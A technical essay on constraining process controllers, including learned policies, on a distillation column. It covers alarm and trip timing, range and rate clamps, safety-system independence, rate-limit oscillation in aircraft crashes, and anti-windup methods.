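The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. The international alarm standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), puts the alarm setpoint, the operator's allowable response time and the threshold where consequences begin on a single timeline. Engineers therefore have to work back from the consequence to find the setpoint.

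Integrity operating windows mark the conditions beyond which equipment is likely to degrade faster than planned. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which covers them in Recommended Practice 584, describes them as limits on process variables that can affect equipment integrity if operation strays outside them for a predetermined time (API, 2021). Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) explains the practice's three levels. Exceeding a critical limit typically causes rapid deterioration within hours to days, and exceeding a standard limit increases degradation over weeks to months. The informational level covers variables that engineers monitor for long-term damage.

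Those are times to damage, so an operator can't tell from them how many minutes are left to respond. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) uses colour-coded zones in which operation at the safe operating limit requires immediate action, while the zone before it often requires only close monitoring. A standard window can lie inside the alarm, as it does on the column.

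### Deriving a range and a move limit

Suppose the engineers want the controller and a disturbance together to stay below the alarm. If the alarm is A degrees above normal, the disturbance is worth D degrees and each t/h of steam adds g degrees, the steam can rise by at most

R = (A − D) / g

With A = 8, D = 5 and g = 4, R is 0.75 t/h, so the first-stage range should end at 20.75 t/h rather than 21.0 t/h. The textbook rule for plant tests gave 1.0 t/h because it left no room for disturbances. Using the largest plausible gain for g is safest, and a gain of 6 °C per t/h would reduce R to 0.5 t/h.

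Several MVs have to share the margin, because the controller may move them all at once in ways that push the process toward the same limit. If cutting reflux by 1 t/h warms the tray by 3 °C, raising steam by 0.5 t/h and cutting reflux by 0.33 t/h together use up the 3 °C of margin left after the disturbance.

If the engineers want a wider range, they have to accept that the controller may cause an alarm. An operator then needs time to step in before the trip. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available by dividing the distance from the alarm setpoint to the hazard by the variable's rate of change, then check the estimate in a dynamic simulation.

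A wide gap between a trip point and a design limit can still leave operators little time to respond. On a simulated xylene column, the normal pressure was 0.6 bar above atmospheric, the trip point was 0.9 and the design limit was 5.3. When Akintoye and Harrow closed the valve on the overhead line, the pressure rose from 0.9 to 5.3 bar in well under 20 minutes. The equipment users' association EEMUA recommends allowing operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to safety alarms. Akintoye and Harrow got the same result for a hot compressor and a falling liquid level, and concluded that an alarm could not count as a protective layer in any of the three cases.

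A move limit gives the operator time by slowing the controller's contribution. Suppose steam takes two minutes to begin warming the tray, and the response then has a time constant of three minutes, the time it takes to complete about 63 per cent of the change. During a steady ramp, the tray temperature trails the steam by five minutes. If a faulty controller adds Δ t/h every minute and an operator stops the ramp w minutes after the alarm, the tray will rise by at most gΔ(w + 5) degrees beyond the alarm. With M degrees between the alarm and the trip, the largest move limit is

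Δ = M / (g(w + 5))

The column has 6 °C between the alarm and the trip, so the first-stage limit of 0.1 t/h per minute gives the operator ten minutes. Allowing 20 minutes requires a limit of 0.06 t/h per minute, and allowing 30 requires about 0.04. If a disturbance warms the tray at the same time, it uses up part of the 6 °C, and the limits must be lower.

The engineers' planned final limits, a range up to 24.0 t/h and moves of 0.5, fail this test. If the controller raises the steam as fast as it can, the steam reaches 24.0 at minute eight and the alarm sounds at about minute nine. By then the column has enough steam to warm the tray by 16 °C, and the trip follows a little over four minutes later. Because of the two-minute delay, the operator would have to cut the steam within about two minutes of the alarm to prevent the trip.

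Lowering the top of the range would make the larger moves acceptable. At 22.0 t/h, the steam adds 8 °C and the disturbance adds 5 °C, so the tray warms by 13 °C, just short of the trip even if nobody responds.

All of this depends on D, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation. Engineers can measure the gain and the delay with step tests, but they have to estimate the largest disturbance from plant history and hazard studies. An input clamp therefore guarantees a process condition only for disturbances up to the size they assumed.

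### When a clamp withholds the correction

The same limits can prevent a move the column needs. Suppose a fault in the feed system would warm the tray by 1 °C a minute for 20 minutes. The controller responds at once and cuts the steam every minute. Each cut is as large as the limits allow in the second and third rows of the table, and 0.25 t/h in the last row.

| Lowest steam flow | Cut per minute | Result |
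|---|---|---|
| 20.0 t/h (no correction) | 0 | Trip at minute 14 |
| 19.0 t/h | 0.10 t/h | Trip at about minute 18 |
| 16.0 t/h | 0.06 t/h | Trip at about minute 17 |
| 16.0 t/h | 0.25 t/h | Peak of about 6 °C, no alarm |

The 0.06 limit would give an operator 20 minutes to deal with a faulty controller, but it causes a trip that a working controller could have avoided. It does even worse than the first-stage limits, despite the wider range.

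Excess steam is the main danger on this column, so the engineers could allow increases of up to 0.06 t/h per minute and cuts of up to 0.5 t/h per minute. This limits a runaway increase without obstructing an emergency cut. Cuts still need a limit because a sudden loss of vapour lets liquid drain through the holes in the trays. The steam also recovers slowly, taking more than an hour to return to 20.0 t/h after a cut of 4.0 t/h.

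Unequal limits also bias the applied steam when the controller's request jitters. If the request alternates each minute between 19.8 and 20.2 t/h, the applied steam alternates between 19.80 and 19.86 t/h. It averages 19.83 t/h instead of 20.0, which leaves the tray about 0.7 °C cooler than intended.

The DCS could also have a simple override that cuts the steam when the tray gets too hot, regardless of the policy's output. The override responds directly to the process condition, like the PLC fallback in the heating network. A filter that predicts process conditions could act earlier if its model is accurate enough.

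### Why the trip is separate from the controller

A trip has to work when the controller, its clamps and the operator have all failed to keep the process within bounds. Plants use a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and valves can bring the process to a safe state. The main standard for these systems is IEC 61511. Its 2003 edition, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), requires an ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. IEC replaced that edition in 2016. The IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) lists expanded requirements on the control system as a protection layer among the changes, and IEC (2026) still sells this version in its current set.

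Independence matters because one faulty thermometer can affect both the policy and the trip. If the tray thermometer reads 10 °C too low, the policy adds steam to a tray that is already hot enough. If the trip uses the same thermometer, it acts only when the tray is actually 24 °C above normal, 1 °C short of the design limit. The 2003 text forbids sharing a device when its failure would both upset the control loop and create a need for the trip, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

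The 2003 edition, as the Bureau of Indian Standards published it, also limits how much designers can rely on an ordinary control system. They may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. That limit is not based on the record of learned controllers. When designers count the control system as a protection layer, they must assume that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. A clamp in the DCS therefore can't replace a trip. It probably deserves even less credit when the policy it restrains runs in the same DCS, because one fault could affect both.

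Plants vary in how far they separate their control and safety systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes a range of arrangements. In the most separate, the two systems use different equipment, often from different suppliers. In others, they keep their own processors but share a network and perhaps an engineer's workstation. In the most integrated, which few plants had adopted at the time, control and safety functions run in the same logic processor. The association warns that cyber-security risks grow with integration.

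It also points out that plants generally change their control systems far more often than their safety systems, and keeping the two separate lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. This seems especially useful with a learned controller, which developers may retrain repeatedly.

Separate equipment can still fail. Akintoye and Harrow recount that a level sensor failed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, so the operator never received the high-level alarm. The independent switch that should have stopped the incoming flow failed too. The tank overflowed, and the spill led to an explosion.

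### Damage below the alarm

Some damage happens too slowly for an alarm to be useful. In guidance on Recommended Practice 584, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020) says that when the feed to a crude distillation unit becomes richer in sulphur, corrosion above 260 °C can speed up, but usually slowly enough for the plant to plan a response. Plants often put alarms on critical limits. AIChE recommends notifying the responsible staff automatically when a variable crosses a critical or standard limit, and reviewing all the windows at least every quarter.

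Suppose the designers of the column's policy gave it a large reward for product purity. After the engineers widen the range, the policy settles at 21.5 t/h of steam, which keeps the tray 6 °C above normal. This is outside the tray's standard window of 5 °C but below the alarm at 8 °C. One pipe has 2 mm of metal to spare. Inspectors had expected it to lose 0.2 mm a year and planned to check it in five years. If the hotter operation raises the loss to 0.5 mm a year, the spare metal will be gone after four years, a year before the planned check.

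Nothing steers the policy away from corrosive conditions unless its designers included corrosion in the training penalty or gave it the window's limits. Its simulator probably doesn't model corrosion either, because two years of temperature and flow data contain little information about pipe thickness. AIChE explains that inspection plans assume certain operating conditions, and that the windows keep those plans valid. A new controller that changes the usual operating point can invalidate an inspection plan without triggering an alarm.

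A range limit is a poor way to control such damage, because it depends on how long the tray stays hot. A better method would be to count the hours above 5 °C and lower the top of the steam range when the monthly total gets too high. A plant that stays inside its windows still corrodes. Inspectioneering notes that the windows should make damage predictable, though not necessarily slow. Short, unexpected upsets can also cause damage that the windows don't typically control, and for these API points to choice of materials, design and operating procedures.

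### Alarms and trips when running close to a limit

When a controller runs a process closer to its limits to increase profit, ordinary variation sets off the alarm more often. Suppose the tray temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C and the DCS takes an independent reading every minute. The table shows how often the alarm at 8 °C would sound.

| Average above normal | Readings above the alarm | Alarms per day |
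|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 0.003% | 0.05 |
| 5 °C | 0.13% | 2 |
| 6 °C | 2.3% | 32 |
| 7 °C | 16% | 192 |

According to Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, about 150 alarms a day is likely to be acceptable and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. If this temperature averaged 7 °C, its alarms alone would exceed the acceptable daily total. Chemical Engineering warns that operators become less able to respond correctly and in time as alarms become more frequent, and that they miss or ignore some at very high rates. The 20 minutes allowed for a response in the move-limit calculation may then be too short.

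Real temperatures drift instead of jumping independently every minute, so alarms would be fewer than in the table but last longer. The International Society of Automation's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) covers two common remedies, deadbands and delays. With a deadband of 2 °C, the alarm would clear only after the tray cooled to 6 °C above normal, which prevents repeated alarms when the temperature hovers around 8 °C above normal. A delay that required two high readings in a row would cut the 32 alarms a day to fewer than one under the table's assumptions, but it would leave the operator one minute less to respond.

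A controller that reduces variation can run closer to the alarm without setting it off more often. If the policy halves the standard deviation to 0.5 °C, an average of 7 °C produces the same 32 alarms a day as 6 °C did before. But reducing everyday variation doesn't necessarily shrink the large upsets that cause trips.

An upset must warm the tray by 14 °C from its normal temperature to set off the trip, but only by 8 °C if the tray already runs 6 °C above normal. Suppose upsets of at least 14 °C happen once in ten years and upsets of at least 8 °C happen once a year. Raising the average temperature by 6 °C then makes the plant need the trip ten times as often. If the trip fails one time in a hundred, the average time between upsets it fails to stop falls from 1,000 years to 100, even though the trip is unchanged.

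Emerson's *Operational Limits* recommends tracking the time a process spends between the alarm and the trip as an early sign that the plant will need the trip more often. The reasoning is plausible, but Emerson sells control systems and gives no data on how well the measure predicts trips. Recording the trips themselves is more direct, but if one is expected only every ten years, a change in their frequency would take a long time to detect.

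The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires the specification for a safety system to state the assumed causes and frequency of demands on each trip. A learned controller that changes the average temperature can make both assumptions wrong, so engineers who plan to widen its range should recalculate the demand rate first, even if the trip setting stays the same.

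## How rate limits cause oscillation

A rate clamp on the column can delay a correction long enough to cause a trip. It can also make a steady loop oscillate. When the controller's request reverses direction, the applied value keeps moving in the old direction until it meets the request, so every correction arrives late. Aircraft have crashed because of this delay, and most of the mathematics and the best-documented cases come from flight control.

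### From a sine wave to a triangle wave

Suppose the steam request follows a sine wave around 20.0 t/h, with an amplitude A of 1.2 t/h and a period of 20 minutes. Its frequency ω is 2π divided by the period, or 0.314 radians per minute. The request changes fastest as it crosses its average, at a rate of Aω, which is 0.38 t/h per minute. If the maximum rate R were higher than that, the limit would never bind. With R at 0.1 t/h per minute, the applied steam can't keep up with the request. It rises at 0.1 t/h per minute for half of each cycle and falls at the same rate for the other half, which makes a triangle wave.

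The applied steam takes a quarter of a cycle to get from its average to its peak, so the peak is

πR / (2ω)

or 0.5 t/h, however large the request. The applied steam turns around when the request, already on its way down, meets it. By then the request has fallen from A to πR/(2ω), and a sine wave takes an angle of

arccos( πR / (2Aω) )

past its peak to do that. This angle is the phase lag. To get the gain, engineers replace the triangle with the sine wave that fits it best, whose height is 8/π² (81 per cent) of the triangle's. Dividing by A gives

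gain = 4R / (πAω)

The formulas hold only if the request is falling faster than R when the applied steam meets it. Otherwise the applied steam follows the request for part of the cycle. R/(Aω) must therefore be below about 0.54. At 0.25, the gain is about 0.32 and the lag is about 67 degrees. The table gives results for several request sizes, all with a 20-minute cycle and a limit of 0.1 t/h per minute.

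| Requested swing | R/(Aω) | Gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 t/h | 1.06 | 1 | None |
| ±0.6 t/h | 0.53 | 0.68 | 34°, or 1.9 minutes |
| ±1.2 t/h | 0.27 | 0.34 | 65°, or 3.6 minutes |
| ±2.4 t/h | 0.13 | 0.17 | 78°, or 4.3 minutes |

*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) derives the same formulas and compares them with a simulated actuator that has some lag of its own. With R/(Aω) at 0.53, the formula gave 33 degrees of added lag and the simulation about 25, so the formula's estimate was conservative.

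### Why the lag matters more than the lost gain

A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error it was meant to remove. A loop therefore keeps swinging if its parts together delay a signal by 180 degrees and return it at its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag a loop can take before that happens, measured at the frequency where its gain is 1. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives a typical phase margin of 45 degrees for the Gripen, a Swedish fighter. By the formulas above, a rate limit adds 45 degrees of lag when a command's fastest rate of change is 2.2 times R. It adds no lag to small commands, so a test that uses only small commands can't reveal the problem.

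The rate limit also reduces the loop gain, which on its own would make most loops more stable. But it also lowers the frequency at which the loop gain equals one, and some loops, such as level control loops, have less phase margin at lower frequencies.

Suppose a small drum collects liquid from the column, and each t/h of imbalance between inflow and outflow changes its level by 1 percentage point a minute. A proportional–integral (PI) controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) sets the outflow, with a gain of 0.2 t/h per percentage point of level error and an integral time of 10 minutes. Without a clamp, this loop is well damped, with a phase margin of 65 degrees. The table shows what happens when the drum starts half full, the inflow rises suddenly and a clamp limits changes in the outflow setpoint to 0.1 t/h per minute.

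| Rise in inflow | Highest level, no clamp | Level with the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 t/h | 3 points above target | 5 above, 1 below, then settles |
| 1.5 t/h | 5 above | 11 above, 22 below, then overflows after an hour and a half |
| 2.0 t/h | 6 above | 20 above, then runs empty after an hour |

The loop recovers from a small upset and loses control after one only half as large again. The dividing line is a rise of

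R √( 3T / K )

where T is the integral time and K is the controller's gain times the drum's (here 0.2 per minute). That comes to 1.2 t/h. At the dividing line the level swings every 49 minutes. For swings that slow, the drum and controller leave only 52 degrees of margin, and the clamp uses all of it. Raising the rate limit to 0.5 t/h per minute raises the line to 6.1 t/h. A tighter clamp, which looks like the safer choice, brings the line closer.

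A related effect is jump resonance, in which a slightly larger input makes a loop's oscillation jump from small to large. *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* derives the conditions for jump resonance under limits on actuator speed and acceleration.

### What happened to the aircraft

In an aircraft, the pilot is the outer controller. A pilot-induced oscillation is an oscillation sustained by the pilot's own attempts to control the aircraft, usually because the aircraft responds about half a cycle late. AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), which summarises a NATO research group's meeting, reports a claim made there that every catastrophic case had involved actuators moving at their maximum rate. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) found the same in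 most of the severe cases that had flight recordings.

The first Gripen prototype crashed on 2 February 1989. Test pilot Lars Rådeström was landing it after its sixth flight when it began to swing violently from side to side, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. The aircraft touched down, yawed and flipped over, and Rådeström escaped with light injuries. FFV Aerotech's *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989) reported the crash the same day. Investigators blamed faults in the control system. AGARD's summary says engineers had identified a potential problem before the flight trials, but nobody acted on the warning in time.

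The second crash happened in front of a festival crowd in Stockholm on 8 August 1993, with the same pilot. Statens haverikommission, the Swedish accident investigation board, reconstructed it from flight recorder data in *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). Coming out of a slow, steep turn, the pilot moved the stick to level the wings. The aircraft rolled faster than in rehearsal and about 20 degrees too far. The pilot corrected sharply to the left and forward, and the control surfaces reached their maximum rate. From then on the aircraft responded later and later, while the pilot kept correcting for what it had just done. About 2.5 seconds after the roll began, the aircraft was uncontrollable. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them slight.

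The pilot had broken two limits by flying too low and at too steep an angle to the airflow. The steep angle switched off an automatic trim function, so the pilot was already holding the stick slightly to the right and reached full deflection when rolling out. But later simulations showed that the aircraft could go out of control at much gentler angles. Statens haverikommission attributed the accident to the control system, which let a pilot command larger movements than the control surfaces could make in time. The Gripen is also unstable by design, so its computer has to move the same surfaces to keep it flying, and the pilot's commands already had them moving as fast as they could.

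Saab had evidence of the danger from simulated landings, in which pilots had to work extremely hard to stay in control once the control surfaces spent more than about 2 per cent of the time at maximum rate. Pilots also moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight, so those tests probably understated the problem. The aircraft had a warning light for rate saturation. During evaluation flights that spring, it came on in hard manoeuvres without any noticeable loss of handling, and the evaluators recommended lowering the warning level or removing the warning. On the day of the crash, the light came on too late to help because engineers had added a one-second delay to prevent false alarms.

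The American YF-22 prototype crashed in 1992 after a pitch oscillation during a low pass. Klyde lists rate-limited control surfaces as a key element of the accident. Air Force investigators found that the aircraft had been in a condition very prone to such oscillations, according to an *Aviation Week* article by Michael Dornheim reposted in the forum thread *F-22 Prang at NAS Fallon, Nevada*. The recordings show the nose moving about half a cycle behind the stick at first and further behind by the end. The pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, did not recognise the oscillation and said later, "I thought something had broken." His inputs kept the oscillation going, but they were a normal response for a pilot whose aircraft seemed to have failed.

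Gradual testing can miss this kind of failure. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes trials of an F-14 with a backup system that cut the tail surfaces' maximum rate from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The test team knew the risk and approached a refuelling tanker in small steps. Handling was good to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket, but on contact the aircraft pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Recordings from a later flight with the same problem showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds, when the task changed from holding formation to hitting a small target. Tripling A cuts R/(Aω) to a third, which would have been enough to saturate the surfaces fully if they had been just short of their limit.

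Rate limits may not have started the oscillations in these cases. Mitchell, Kish and Seo, in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting*, point out that many of the aircraft seemed prone to oscillate before saturation began. Klyde concludes that saturation can trigger an oscillation or result from one, and that severe saturation sometimes occurs without an oscillation. There is stronger evidence that saturation makes an oscillation grow when it might otherwise have died out.

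### Removing the lag, and predicting it

Saab's remedy was phase compensation, which lets the output reverse when the request does, rather than only once the two meet. Suppose the steam request rises from 20.0 to 22.0 t/h in four minutes and then falls back just as fast, with a rate limit of 0.1 t/h per minute. With an ordinary clamp, the output has reached 20.4 t/h when the request reverses, and it keeps rising for another 2.7 minutes. With phase compensation, the output starts falling at once and is back at 20.0 t/h by minute eight.

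The simplest version can leave the output offset from the request. If the request turns at 22.0 t/h but drifts down only to 21.0, at 0.1 t/h per minute, the clamp's output falls with it from 20.4 to 19.4 and ends up 1.6 t/h too low. A practical design has to remove this offset without bringing back the lag. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996) described a new method for the Gripen, and *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters recover much of the lost phase with very little temporary offset. FlightGlobal reported after the initial flight trials that the Gripen's new software had 11 filters, covering pitch, roll and yaw, which reduced the pilot's commands as the control surfaces neared their maximum speed.

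Phase compensation looks less attractive in a process plant than in a fighter, because a temporary offset in steam can spoil product. Making the controller less aggressive while it is saturated may suit a plant better. Klyde tested this approach on a research aircraft, with a system that pushed back on the stick and scaled down the pilot's commands when the response lagged behind them.

Engineers can also check a design before anyone flies it. In the 1990s Holger Duda, at the German aerospace centre DLR, proposed the open-loop onset point criterion. The engineer finds the lowest frequency at which a full-sized input drives the limiter to its maximum rate, then cuts the loop at the limiter and calculates the gain and phase of the rest of the loop at that frequency. The engineer plots the two values as a point on a chart of gain against phase. If the point lies above a boundary on the chart,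 saturation is likely to cause a sudden jump in lag and then an oscillation.

If the drum's inflow swings by 1.5 t/h either way, the clamp starts to bind when a swing takes about 108 minutes. At that frequency the loop has a gain of 6.8 and is only 30 degrees short of the 180 degrees at which corrections reinforce the error. The criterion is meant to detect this combination of high gain and small margin. If the inflow swings by only 0.4 t/h, the clamp does not bind at any frequency. Duda's boundary is for piloted aircraft, so a process engineer would have to confirm a borderline result by simulation.

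### Supervisory loops and slow valves

In a cascade, the lower loop can act as the rate limit. In the interview series *Model Predictive Control*, Greg McMillan warns that an upper loop can move the lower loop's setpoint faster than the lower loop can respond, which causes "a burst of oscillations". His remedy is external reset feedback, in which a tracking signal sends the lower loop's measured value to the upper controller's integral term in place of the controller's own request. In the drum example with the outflow setpoint in use fed back, the level still rises 20 points after the 2.0 t/h upset, but then it falls only 10 points below target and settles.

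An MPC controller avoids the problem differently, because its model includes how the lower loops respond. Mark Darby adds in the same interview that retuning a PID loop makes the model wrong if the loop then responds quite differently. A rate clamp added in the DCS after the plant tests should have a similar effect whenever it binds, since the model will predict steam that hasn't arrived.

Slow valves cause the same lag on a shorter timescale. A valve that needs 60 seconds to travel from closed to open moves at 1.7 per cent per second. If the flow controller's output swings by 10 per cent either way every 20 seconds, the valve lags by 34 degrees, and the lag grows to 65 degrees if the swing doubles to 20 per cent. A flow loop that looks well tuned in quiet operation can therefore start to cycle after a large setpoint change from the supervisory controller.

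McMillan and Darby describe the mechanism from experience but give no amplitudes or periods, and published plant cases that do seem to be rare. One reason may be that engineers blame the valve or the tuning. A sticking valve also makes a loop cycle, and Darby notes that one such valve can set several MVs cycling and that detuning the controller usually doesn't help. On a trend chart, a sticking valve tends to show up as a small, regular cycle even when nothing is disturbing the process. A rate limit causes an oscillation only after a large enough upset, and the applied signal moves in straight lines that all have the same slope.

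### When a slow plant is safe

A process that changes over hours is often safe from rate-limit oscillation because the limit never binds. A steam request that swings by 0.5 t/h either way over an hour changes by at most 0.05 t/h per minute, half the column's first-stage limit. Slow swings can still saturate a tight clamp if they are large enough, as the drum's 49-minute cycle does.

When the limit does bind, a stable process with moderate tuning usually recovers. Suppose a PI controller with an integral time of three minutes moves the steam to control the tray temperature, which has a two-minute delay and a three-minute time constant. Without a clamp, the loop becomes unstable when the controller's gain exceeds 0.59 t/h per degree. With a rate clamp, a large upset can also start a growing oscillation at gains between 0.375 and 0.59. Below 0.375, the clamp can't keep an oscillation going after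 an upset of any size, and only makes the error larger and longer. Normal tuning would put the gain at about 0.19. This changes if the integral time is much shorter than the process's time constant. A vessel that takes five hours to settle behaves much like the drum if its controller tries to correct it within minutes.

The drum is an integrating process, so its level keeps rising or falling for as long as the flows differ. With proportional control alone, its loop would recover from any upset in the table, but with a lasting offset, which is 10 points after a 2.0 t/h rise. The risk comes with integral action, which a learned policy may add without anyone having chosen it. If the policy outputs changes to the setpoint and the software adds each change to the previous request, the requests accumulate as an integral term does. Adding each change to the setpoint in use avoids this.

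With an unstable process, a tight rate limit can make recovery impossible for any controller. Consider a reactor whose temperature error doubles every ten minutes unless the cooling changes, and in which each extra t/h of cooling water removes 0.5 °C a minute. If b is that cooling effect and the error grows at a fractional rate of λ per minute (here 0.069), the largest error from which the reactor can recover, starting from normal cooling, is

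bR / λ²

With R at 0.1 t/h per minute, that is about 10 °C, even if the controller immediately starts raising the cooling as fast as it can. If it reacts five minutes late, the figure drops to 7 °C. Halving the rate limit halves both figures.

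## Windup in conventional and learned controllers

A range limit can delay a correction much longer than a rate limit does if the value stored in the controller's memory keeps growing while the limit binds, because the controller must then reduce the excess first. Engineers call this windup. It is best known in the integral term of PID controllers, but learned controllers can have memories too, and something similar can happen during training.

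### Integral windup on the column

Suppose a PI controller with no move limit sets the column's steam within the first-stage range of 19.0 to 21.0 t/h. Its integral term adds 0.05 t/h for every °C-minute of accumulated error. A cold feed keeps the tray 2 °C below target for 30 minutes, so the accumulated error reaches 60 °C-minutes and the integral term adds 3.0 t/h. This raises the controller's request from 20.0 to 23.0 t/h, although the clamp has held the steam at 21.0 t/h since minute ten.

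The feed then recovers and the tray becomes 1 °C too hot. The integral term falls by 0.05 t/h a minute, but it has to lose 2.0 t/h before the request drops below 21.0 t/h. The column therefore gets the maximum steam for another 40 minutes, even though the tray is too hot. Proportional action with a gain of 0.15 t/h per degree shortens this only to 37 minutes.

A tighter clamp makes the wait longer. If the range ended at 20.5 t/h and the errors were the same, the integral term would need 50 minutes to unwind.

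### Ways to stop the build-up

Conditional integration stops the integral term from growing once the output reaches a limit. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it in an RL-tuned PID controller. The rule should still let the integral term move back towards the permitted range, or a controller with only integral action would stay at the limit permanently.

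A cruder method caps the integral term at a fixed share of the actuator's range. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) puts this share at perhaps 50 to 80 per cent. On the column, 80 per cent would be 0.8 t/h. With that cap, the tray would settle 0.5 °C too cold if it needed 21.0 t/h of steam to stay on target.

Back-calculation feeds the difference between the applied and requested values back into the integral term. With r for the request, a for the applied value, e for the error and a one-minute interval, the column's integral term I becomes

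I(k+1) = I(k) + 0.05 e(k) + (a(k) − r(k)) / T

The correction time T, in minutes, sets how strongly the difference pulls the integral term back. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, warn that a long T slows recovery and that a very short T can make the controller aggressive near its limit.

A short T can be dangerous when a reading is false. Suppose the steam is steady at 20.8 t/h and the thermometer reads 10 °C too low for one minute. Proportional action raises the request to 22.3 t/h, 1.3 t/h above the limit of 21.0. With T at one minute, the correction removes the full 1.3 t/h from the integral term, and the steam drops to 20.0 t/h when the reading returns to normal. With T at five minutes, the integral term ends up at 1.04 t/h, so the steam goes to the limit instead.

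The incremental form calculates a change and adds it to the previous value. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) shows that adding the change to the controller's own previous output reproduces ordinary PID control exactly, so this version winds up in the same way. Adding the change to the previous applied value instead prevents the build-up. This second version behaves much like back-calculation with a correction time of one interval, and has the same weakness to false readings.

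The table compares the methods after the 30-minute cold spell, without proportional action.

| Method | Request at minute 30, t/h | Delay before the steam falls |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.0 | 40 minutes |
| Back-calculation, T = 20 minutes | 22.3 | 16 minutes |
| Back-calculation, T = 5 minutes | 21.5 | 5 minutes |
| Conditional integration | 21.0 | None |
| Incremental form, from the applied value | 21.1 | None |

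A PI controller can also get its integral action by passing the limited output through a slow filter and adding the result to the next request. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this arrangement in a speed controller that adapts to data. On the column, the filter's output would approach 1.0 t/h without exceeding it. External reset feedback, which McMillan recommends for cascades, works on the same principle.

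The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) states more generally that a controller that uses its past outputs should use the values that actually reached the process. It suggests putting a copy of the actuator's limits inside the controller, which avoids an extra measurement, but the copy has to stay accurate. If an operator lowers the DCS limit to 20.5 t/h and the copy is still set to 21.0, windup can occur between the two values.

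### Why predictive controllers mostly avoid windup

An MPC controller's correction for past prediction errors is accurate only if its model starts from the steam the column really received.

Suppose a feed change cools the tray by 6 °C under the one-move controller without move suppression. Removing the error would take 1.5 t/h more steam, but the limit allows only 1.0 t/h, so the tray stays 2 °C too cold. If the controller uses the applied value, it keeps estimating the feed's effect at 6 °C for as long as the feed change lasts. When the feed recovers, the estimate drops to zero and the steam returns to 20.0 t/h at once.

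Suppose the clamp is in the DCS, the controller doesn't receive the applied value, and its own upper limit is 24.0 t/h. It requests 21.5 t/h and predicts that the tray will be on target. The tray is still 2 °C too cold, so the controller adds the missing 2 °C to its estimate of the feed's effect and requests 22.0 t/h. The request climbs by 0.5 t/h a minute until it reaches 24.0 t/h. After the feed recovers, the request takes three minutes to return to the clamp's limit, or six minutes with a move suppression factor of 16.

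Putting the limit in the MPC calculation prevents this. For shortfalls with other causes, such as low steam pressure, the model should use the measured flow.

### Range and rate limits together

Most simple remedies for windup were designed for range limits, and Sarhadi examined whether they can also handle rate limits. He simulated an underwater vehicle whose rudder can turn up to 20 degrees either way, at up to 30 degrees per second. He tested two simple controllers that use the full difference between the rudder's commanded and actual positions, so the correction acts under either limit.

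One controller has proportional and derivative action but no integral term. It subtracts four times the difference between its command and the rudder's actual position from the command. This puts the command a fifth of the way from the rudder's position to the uncorrected command. When the command reverses, the rudder has less distance to make up, so it follows sooner. The other controller has an integral term and feeds the difference into it.

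In a demanding series of heading changes, both controllers became unstable without the corrections. With the corrections, their accumulated squared error was about 4 per cent lower than that of an MPC controller that included both limits in its calculation. The MPC controller moved the rudder less, scoring 280 on a measure of rudder movement, compared with 366 and 445 for the simple controllers. It also tolerated an extra delay of 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.37 and 0.12 seconds for the simple controllers.

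The first controller became unstable even though it had no integral term to wind up. Sarhadi therefore describes windup more broadly, as a mismatch between a controller's output and its internal state, and notes that slow or unstable modes can also cause it. The results come from one simulated vehicle with one actuator, and Sarhadi warns that they may not generalise. The small delay margins would be especially worrying on a process like the column, where steam takes two minutes to begin warming the tray.

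### Tuning the correction by reinforcement learning

Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, used RL to set the strength of the correction. They wrote a PID controller as a tiny neural network whose four weights are the three PID gains and a back-calculation gain, ρ. The clamp is the network's last step. A second, much larger network learns to score the controller's actions, and the training program uses those scores to adjust the four weights. Because the weights are the controller's gains, engineers can start from the gains already running on a plant and read the result as an ordinary PID controller.

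Lawrence and colleagues tested this on a simulated process with three equal lags, starting from proportional and integral gains given by a standard tuning rule. The setpoint usually switched between 1 and 1.5, but in about a tenth of the training runs it rose to 3. Training changed the integral gain and ρ considerably but barely changed the proportional gain. After training, the controller tracked the setpoint more smoothly. In a separate comparison, larger values of ρ brought the controller off its limit faster.

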